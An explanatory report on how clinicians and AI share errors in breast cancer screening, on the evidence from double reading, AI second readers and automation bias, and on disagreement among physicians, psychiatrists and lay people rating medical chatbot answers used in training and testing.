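A hospital can measure how often its clinicians and an AI model are wrong about the same patients. Amoei and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' diagnoses before they see the model's output, running the model on the same information, and comparing both with a reference standard. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinicians could therefore correct up to 60 of the model's 75 errors, but they could also replace up to 80 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

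If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed some limit, such as 1.2 times the number expected by chance. That limit may be too strict, because physicians and the best-covering model in the 2025 study shared about 1.4 times as many misses as expected by chance, and pooling still helped.

It is also hard to show that a model meets such a limit. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 would contain about ten such cases.

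Doctors and AI models whose errors are independent in an audit may not make independent errors in everyday use. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a language model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered second, but 3% when it answered first. In another trial, wrong recommendations from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgment first in everyday use as well as in the audit, and hospitals to repeat the audit after every major change to the model.

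## Disagreement in working breast screening programmes

Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and cancer registries later record which women developed cancer. Together, the screening and registry records cover hundreds of thousands of women screened under ordinary working conditions, and they show which of the women whose readers disagreed developed cancer.

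### How two readings become one decision

In double reading, two readers each examine the mammogram and decide whether anything looks suspicious. If neither flags it, the woman gets a negative result and is invited again in two or three years. If at least one flags it, the case usually goes to *arbitration*, a further review to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Many programmes hold this review as a consensus meeting. In Norway, the two radiologists discuss the case and consult a third if they can't agree, while in Germany, a head radiologist always takes part.

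A flag from one of the two readers is enough to start a discussion but not to recall the woman. Some British services arbitrate only disagreements and recall every woman whom both readers flagged, while others arbitrate every case that either reader flagged.

The two readings aren't always independent. At four of the five NHS screening services described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A second reader who knows that a colleague has cleared a mammogram may search it less carefully.

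### The Norwegian record

In Norway's national screening programme, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to consensus. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 487,118 women who attended the programme between 2006 and 2017.

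The last column of the table counts cancers found later in women who were not recalled. Some were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The others were found at the next screen.

| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Not recalled | Cancers found later in women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 3,234 | 54 |
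| One radiologist | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 27,008 | 340 |
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 437,096 | 2,385 |

For 697 of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers (23.0%), one of the two radiologists had given a negative score. An average radiologist working alone would have flagged about 88% of the cancers that the pair found.

If the programme had recalled only women whom both radiologists flagged, and had otherwise decided as it did, it would have missed those 697 cancers and spared 8,113 healthy women a recall, or about 12 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. The missed cancers would have been somewhat less dangerous than average. Their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for cancers that both radiologists flagged. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts, made up 25% of them, compared with 16% of the cancers that both flagged.

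If the programme had recalled every flagged woman, it would have recalled 30,242 more women, raising the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3%. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 394 of these additional women, 117 of them before the next screen. Even if the extra tests had caught all 394 cancers, there would have been about 76 false alarms for each one.

The true number of false alarms per cancer found was probably higher, because the later cancer wasn't always where the radiologist had seen something. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review of women who developed an interval cancer after a recall that had found nothing. In 42.9% of these cases, the cancer was the same finding that had prompted the recall. If that share also held for the dismissed women, recalling them all would have found about 170 cancers, with almost 180 false alarms for each. However, about a fifth of the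 women had no next screen in the data, so some later cancers may be missing.

By the reasoning used earlier to choose a quorum, the rule requiring both flags suits someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Recalling every woman with at least one flag suits someone who puts the ratio above 76, or perhaps 180. Between those values, discussion does better than either fixed rule because it can recall some women with a single flag and dismiss others. Among women with a single flag, 7.9% of those recalled had cancer, while 1.3% of those dismissed were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screen.

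About 3.9 in 1,000 dismissed women had an interval cancer, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 women whom both radiologists had cleared. After adjusting for age and whether it was a woman's first screen, the dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer. Their interval cancers were no milder than others, with a median diameter of 20 mm. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two. This would take one radiologist's concern into account without calling for immediate tests, but it would also mean more mammograms and more false alarms.

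### AI as the second reader in the NHS

Britain is short of radiologists, and replacing one of the two readers with software would save much of their time. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Google's software couldn't process 8.7% of the cases, and a few others lacked adequate records, which left 45,602 women. In one arm of the study, the two original readers' decisions determined which cases went to arbitration. In the other, the AI's decision replaced the second reader's.

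Most earlier studies had only simulated arbitration. In this study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. They could see the earlier readers' opinions and any marks from the AI. The study then compared the results with diagnoses over 39 months.

Accuracy was no worse with AI than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Sensitivity is low in both arms because the study counted every cancer diagnosed up to and including the next screen, three years later. The next table groups the cancers by when they were diagnosed. "Before" is the share that at least one reader, human or AI, had flagged, and "after" is the share that the arbitrators still recalled.

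| When the cancer came to light | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screen (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The 100% is true by definition, since a cancer could only count as found at this screen if one of the original readers had flagged it. The figure beside it is more informative, because the original arbitrators had recalled all 352 of these women, while the new pairs dismissed about 26 of them after judging the same mammograms. Whether a woman flagged by only one reader is recalled evidently depends partly on who arbitrates, although the new pairs also knew that no patient's care depended on their answer.

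With AI as the second reader, the two readers between them flagged at least twice as many interval and next-round cancers as two humans did, but almost all of that advantage disappeared at arbitration. Kelly and colleagues had simulated the same replacement using records from five services, with no one arbitrating the new disagreements. In that simulation, the number of cancers found rose by about 18% to 20%. With real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

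The arrangement cut the number of first and second readings by 46%, even after counting the cases that the software couldn't process. But arbitrations rose by 53%, because the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a person did. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by about 40%.

### Why early cancers are hard to defend at arbitration

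The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screen. Another 28 emerged before the next screen, and 52 emerged at that screen. The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI's recall of 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for each of the 93.

In many of the 93 cases, the AI's recall was correct only by luck. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. For 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators could look at the marked spot, correctly see nothing wrong, and send home a woman with cancer. For the other 48, the AI had marked at least one cancer, and in half of those cases it had made no stray marks.

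A cancer that doctors won't diagnose for another one to three years is usually faint on the mammogram, if it is visible at all. The arbitrators also saw about fourteen healthy women for every one with cancer, so someone who argues for recall because of a faint shadow will usually be wrong. Since arbitration exists to reduce false alarms, a good panel will dismiss most such shadows.

Earlier mammograms can also lead readers to dismiss a cancer. Three-quarters of the 93 women had previous images available, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Readers tend to consider an area harmless if it looks the same as it did three years ago, but a slow-growing cancer may also have changed very little. The software didn't analyse previous images, and 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they thought it was unreliable in such cases.

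The software also drew a box around a suspicious area without showing why it was suspicious or how suspicious it was. A radiologist who has flagged a mammogram can explain to colleagues what looked wrong, but here the arbitrators had to guess. Stray boxes made this harder, and they were almost three times as common in the 93 cases as in cancers where the arbitrators agreed with the AI.

Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because arbitrators also dismissed about three-fifths of the interval and next-round cancers that a human reader had flagged in the two-human arm. With AI, they dismissed about three-quarters. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus meetings in a Swedish trial recalled 57.2% of women flagged by both radiologists, 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by AI alone. Yet the women recalled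 because of AI more often turned out to have cancer, as the title of Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* indicates. This suggests that panels demanded stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by AI than one flagged by a colleague, though it doesn't show how many cancers a more lenient panel would have found.

In the London study, 3.9% of the women whom arbitrators cleared against the AI's advice were found to have cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women. As in Norway, the dismissed alarms were still somewhat informative. Warren and colleagues mention several ways to use them, such as offering certain women an earlier follow-up or recalling women directly when the AI's confidence is very high.

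### AI in live screening

Studies of past mammograms can't show whether extra tests would have found a cancer that nobody investigated at the time. Three studies let AI add cases for review while screening was under way:

- Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software scored as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and the radiologist could reconsider.
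- de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Double reading and arbitration went ahead as usual, and readers then took another look at any woman whom the AI would have recalled but they hadn't.
- Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany. The AI acted as a third reader whose flag was enough to send a case to the consensus meeting.

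| Study | Cases the AI added for review | Women recalled as a result | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 91 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 10 | 12 |

Much of the difference between the studies must come from the thresholds. The software in the first study gave an alert only for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, so an alert was worth taking seriously. In GEMINI, the AI created extra work for the readers on 12% of all women, nearly all of them healthy. A threshold can also become unsuitable when the mammograms change. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at two London services, using a threshold based on older images. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, while the first human readers flagged 4% to 5%, and the team had to make the threshold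 stricter.

GEMINI also shows that a second discussion can catch a cancer that the first one dismissed. Four of the 11 women with an extra cancer had already been through arbitration, and the readers changed their minds after seeing the AI's marks. They still dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 added cases, most often because the area hadn't changed since the previous mammogram. The area was also often unchanged in the cancers that arbitrators dismissed in London. The Scottish women haven't yet had three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the dismissals were mistakes.

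The large German study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at almost the same recall rate. However, radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI software. Some used it for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and got similar results with several methods, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, and the study doesn't yet show what happened to those women.

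Lehnen and colleagues show most clearly how people and software differ. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. Nine were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors that some drugs target. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found the ten extra cancers but missed four or five others. The numbers are small, but a programme that counted only the total would overlook that it was missing some dangerous cancers while finding more slow-growing ones. Kelly and colleagues found no such pattern in their larger simulation, where most of the extra cancers found with AI were high-risk.

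### Fewer interval cancers?

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a better measure of benefit because a programme that catches dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer of them. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

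*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but the trial didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

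Most of that measured rise in sensitivity could have occurred without any benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all the extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would have stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, and sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

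Some evidence suggests that patients did benefit. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers the extra cancers a genuine benefit because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. The trial covered only one screening round, as the radiologist Wendie Berg notes in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), and later rounds will show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers. More evidence should come from England, where a trial launched in November 2026 is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

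### When readers rely on the AI's prompts

An AI that marks suspicious areas while a radiologist is still reading can also change where the radiologist looks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it six weeks later. The team deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

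The AI's missed cancers harmed the readers' accuracy more than its false marks did. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also stopped slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers were able to reject some false prompts.

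The size of the drop wouldn't apply directly to a clinic, where far fewer than a quarter of mammograms show a cancer that the AI has missed. The readers also always did the AI session second and had little experience with such software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists became more accurate with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. A habit of concentrating on the areas the AI marks could explain both results, since it saves effort when the marks are right but can lead radiologists to miss a cancer elsewhere.

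The large German study contains a hint of this in routine screening. Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI software, they found 25 in 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The difference is only just larger than chance would easily produce, and the radiologists' choice of software could explain it. But radiologists would be expected to find fewer cancers if they see a "normal" tag before they read the mammogram.

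Getting the radiologist's own judgment first, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, should avoid much of the problem. The German alerts appeared only after the radiologist had cleared the mammogram, and GEMINI withheld the AI's opinion until the usual double reading and arbitration were over. Adding more marks so that fewer cancers go unmarked also slows reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted in Hall's (2026) *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on local cases, because radiologists used to good performance may not notice when an update makes it worse.

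### Cancers nobody flagged, and cancers that didn't matter

In Norway, 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%) arose in women whom both radiologists had cleared, so their mammograms never went to a consensus meeting. Some of these tumours grew quickly after the screen, and others did not show on the mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a study of a Swiss programme, found that radiologists reviewing the mammograms saw nothing abnormal in 68.9% of interval cancers and considered the other 31.1% potentially missed.

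If the Swiss share held in Norway, about 230 of the 735 cancers would have been visible in hindsight. That is more than would be expected if two radiologists made independent mistakes. Each missed about 13% of the cancers that the other caught and consensus confirmed. If each had also missed 13% of the cancers that the other overlooked, both would have missed only about 52, or about 113 counting the cancers in women whom consensus dismissed. The comparison is rough because hindsight makes faint signs easier to see, but it suggests that radiologists tend to overlook the same cancers.

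Software could find some of these cancers if its mistakes differ from those of human readers. In Kelly and colleagues' data, Google's AI flagged 25.0% of future interval cancers but precisely located only 58.1% of those. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that appeared after screening with a newer, three-dimensional kind of mammography. An AI model marked the right place in 35% of them and the wrong place in 24%.

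Screening records also can't identify *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find, so nobody sees how an individual tumour would have developed untreated, and every detection is recorded as a success. In the large German study, DCIS, which doesn't always become invasive, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. A reader or AI that is good at finding harmless tumours will look more sensitive than one that doesn't flag them. Some of the 697 Norwegian cancers that only one radiologist flagged may also have been harmless, so that rule may avoid more than 12 false alarms for each harmful cancer missed.

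These records don't show what lay raters could contribute, because the readers were radiologists or, in Britain, also radiographers and other health professionals with special training. Developers who use people to check medical chatbots could still copy the procedure by letting any rater's flag start a discussion and recording the flags that are dismissed. They would find it harder than screening programmes do to learn which dismissals were wrong. Missed cancers are eventually recorded in a registry, but developers seldom learn what happened to people who followed a chatbot's advice.

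## Ratings of medical chatbot answers by doctors and lay people

Developers of medical chatbots have no registry of outcomes to check against, so they rely largely on people's opinions of the answers. Those opinions influence what a chatbot writes and how well it scores on tests.

### How a rating becomes a training signal or a test score

In training, a rater usually compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, describe what happens next. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict raters' choices, and developers then adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula gives each answer a score r:

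probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A, its score is about 0.85 above B's. A chatbot that simply maximises the score will then give answers like A every time, and the other 30% of raters will have no effect on what it writes. If those raters preferred B because A left out an urgent warning, the chatbot will learn to leave it out.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Developers also have raters label answers as safe or unsafe and use the labels to train filters that block harmful content.

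Tests often use rubrics instead. Each criterion in HealthBench is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI grader, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria an answer meets. Physicians judged some of the same answers to check the grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, which was 55% to 75% of the time depending on the topic.

### Why physicians split over the same answer

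Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. For each verdict, a physician judged whether one answer met one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. Two physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time. They would have disagreed 35% of the time if they had given verdicts at random with the same 77% pass rate. Their agreement was therefore a little under 0.4 on the kappa scale.

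Consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Adjusting for a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would therefore not have resolved most of the disputes. The disagreement rate implies that about 60% of the variance arises between physicians judging the same case. Most of that must come from doctors who are strict about one answer and lenient about another, or who would judge the same answer differently on another day.

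Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about asking users for more context. It was 25.8% on criteria about emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict could train a chatbot to tell someone who needs an ambulance to stay home.

Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with disagreement between graders. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer.

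One possible reason is that doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that an answer should say so. But if a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one doctor may imagine a newborn, who needs urgent care, and another a healthy ten-year-old. They may then disagree about the chatbot's answer even though they would agree on how to treat each child.

The type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The length and wording of the texts did little to predict the rest, with an AUC of 58%, compared with 78% for the models that predicted disagreement about retinal photographs. A developer therefore can't yet pick out the disputed answers automatically and send only those for a second opinion.

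### More raters or better cases

Suppose 60% of all physicians would pass a particular answer. A panel of three physicians voting by majority would pass it 65% of the time, and a panel of fifteen would pass it 79% of the time, so even the larger panel would fail it about one time in five. A developer who kept only the majority's verdict would not know how divided the doctors were.

Better cases might reduce disagreement more for the same money. If filling the gaps in incomplete conversations brought disagreement down to the level seen in complete ones, the rate in this part of the data would fall from about 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic, because incomplete conversations may also be difficult in other ways.

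However, real users leave out details, and a test made up only of complete questions can't show whether a chatbot asks for what is missing. Developers could keep the incomplete questions and write more specific criteria. Doctors may each imagine a different child when the criterion is "responds appropriately to the fever". They would all look for the same thing if it were "asks the child's age, or says at what age a fever is an emergency".

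Adding raters is more worthwhile if doctors are simply inconsistent, because random errors average out. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. Developers could measure this cheaply by slipping some repeated cases into each doctor's work.

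### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari and colleagues found a different pattern in mental health, where the raters differed systematically. Three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Before scoring, they practised and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, on a measure where values below 0.40 count as poor.

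The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert A, gave 170 responses a 4 on this scale, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, A said they were satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C said they gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, since the AI has no information about how isolated the user is or whom else they might consult.

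Expert A found the boundaries good and gave them a 4, while expert C found them poor and gave them a 2, but their average is 3, the same as if both had found them middling. The average also doesn't show what would improve the response. If another response stated that it was from an AI but never suggested seeing anyone, A might give it a 2 and C a 4, which also average 3. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the two responses as equally good, although the first lacks a disclaimer and the second lacks a referral.

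The figure of 163 out of 170 overstates how often the experts disagreed over particular responses. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), so almost any group of responses that A liked would have received mostly 2s from C. The two differed mainly in how strictly they scored. Subtracting each rater's average would remove that difference, but C's scores would then contain almost no information about which responses were better.

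The physicians in HealthBench, by contrast, hardly differed in overall strictness. They judged yes or no whether responses met written criteria, whereas the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what good boundaries require. A developer could split the boundaries scale into two questions, whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. The developer would still have to decide whether a chatbot must always give the disclaimer, but could decide this explicitly instead of averaging the ratings.

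Some differences are harder to split up. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, while Expert B worried more that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert B said there is "no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion or adjudication would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

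The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues recommend treating high disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour. But the two averages differ by only 0.14 points, so a developer who wants extra care in conversations about suicide would do better to rely on the topic than on how much the ratings vary. The study also can't show how common each outlook is, because the ratings came from three psychiatrists trained in the United States.

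### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

Different kinds of rater may also notice different faults. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of questions meant to provoke biased medical answers. In one part of the study, physicians, health equity experts and consumers judged answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 to both ordinary and provocative medical questions. They looked for bias such as stereotyping, leaving out some groups or accepting a prejudiced premise. At least three raters of each kind judged most answers.

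| Rater group | Answers judged biased by majority vote (of 238) | Individual ratings that reported bias | Agreement within the group (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4 | 8% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 19 | 22% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 50 | 43% | 0.02 |

Nobody knows which answers really were biased, so these ratings can't establish that consumers found most of the bias and physicians overlooked it. The low agreement among raters, shown in the last column, is another reason to doubt it. Alpha is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance. The consumers' alpha was close to 0, so their flags were almost unrelated to which answer they were reading. The experts' agreement was also poor.

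Ratings depended much more on who the reader was. Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black participants reported bias more often than white participants, even after adjustment for age and gender. Only about three consumers rated each answer, so its ratings depended heavily on whether those consumers were young. A developer who wants to know how patients would receive an answer would need many more readers per answer, with the same mix of ages for every answer, and should report results for each group separately.

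The gap between physicians and equity experts also depended on the questions. Across the seven EquityMedQA datasets, physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity experts in 13%.

Some biased answers contain a factual error, and a single rater who objects to one can be right. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged the answer, so a majority vote in either group would have cleared it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney-function formulas over newer ones without the adjustment. An equity expert who doesn't know about the newer formulas can't spot this problem, and a physician who learned the old ones may also miss it.

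A rule that sends an answer for review if any one rater flags it would have caught the skin myth. But the rule would be nearly useless with raters who flag as often as these consumers. If three of them flagged independently, at least one would flag about 81% of all answers. With three physicians, the rule would send at most about 22% of answers for review. Pfohl and colleagues didn't show consumers the skin question, so it is unknown whether those consumers would have spotted the myth.

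### When lay ratings reward confident error

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* shows that lay people can misjudge medical accuracy. Lay readers in the study couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' replies. The AI answers came from GPT-3, an early language model, and physicians had sorted them by accuracy.

| Source of the answer | Readers who considered it valid | Average trust (1 to 5) | How well readers felt they understood it (1 to 5) |
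|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Readers trusted the accurate AI answers slightly more than the inaccurate ones, but they were about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors' replies. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to reward the clear style of the AI answers but would barely penalize their mistakes. The low-accuracy group included answers that physicians considered only doubtful, so not all of this trust was misplaced.

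Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for lay people to notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings differed between the models, while the lay people rated all three favourably. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, whereas the lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. All three models' answers might have deserved high marks for clarity.

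A warm tone can also raise ratings without making the advice safer. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated chatbot replies above physicians' on empathy, trust and quality. The chatbot's replies had more praise for seeking help, validation and encouragement to follow up. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and greater potential for harm.

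Patients sometimes trust a chatbot's answers less than a physician's. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general education, the panel gave about 22% of both the chatbot's and the physicians' replies one of the two lowest trust ratings. When the messages involved a medical decision, it gave those ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. The panel also considered the chatbot's replies to these messages less complete. Patients may notice an evasive answer more easily than a fluent one that is wrong.

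People with a disease may still misjudge the accuracy of answers about it. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three doctors and three patients compared specialists' and GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. The doctors found the specialists' answers more accurate, while the patients found GPT-3.5's slightly more accurate. Both groups found GPT-3.5's answers more complete.

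Raters can agree about which answer is better but disagree about which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39, and they often disagreed about which answers contained them. The expert also found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, and the beginner in 4. A developer could save money by using the beginner to choose the better answer, but not to find and remove wrong doses.

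### What lay people can judge

The same studies suggest better questions for lay raters, such as whether they understand an answer. Doctors' answers often do badly on this. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave physicians' answers average scores of 2.1 to 2.5, while experts gave them a perfect 5.00 on every measure. The experts' scores didn't vary, which suggests that the physicians' answers were a fixed baseline, so the size of the gap means little. But the patients' low scores still suggest that a correct answer may not serve its reader.

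People can also think they understand an answer when they don't. Developers could ask readers what they would do next and how soon, then have doctors check whether that would be safe. This is more informative than asking readers whether they trust the answer. For example, if half the readers of an answer about chest pain would wait until after the weekend to seek care, the answer has failed, even if they found it clear.

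Patients can also contribute what they know from living with a disease. Patients had helped write the original answers to 20 of the bowel disease questions, mostly ones about emotional matters. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's answers did worse than these, though they roughly matched the specialists' answers overall.

Only patients can say whether they want advice from a chatbot, and their ratings of its answers don't show whether they do. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), chatbot answers were rated higher than human therapists' answers. Yet 76% of the users preferred to take mental health questions to a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots to patients for general mental health information.

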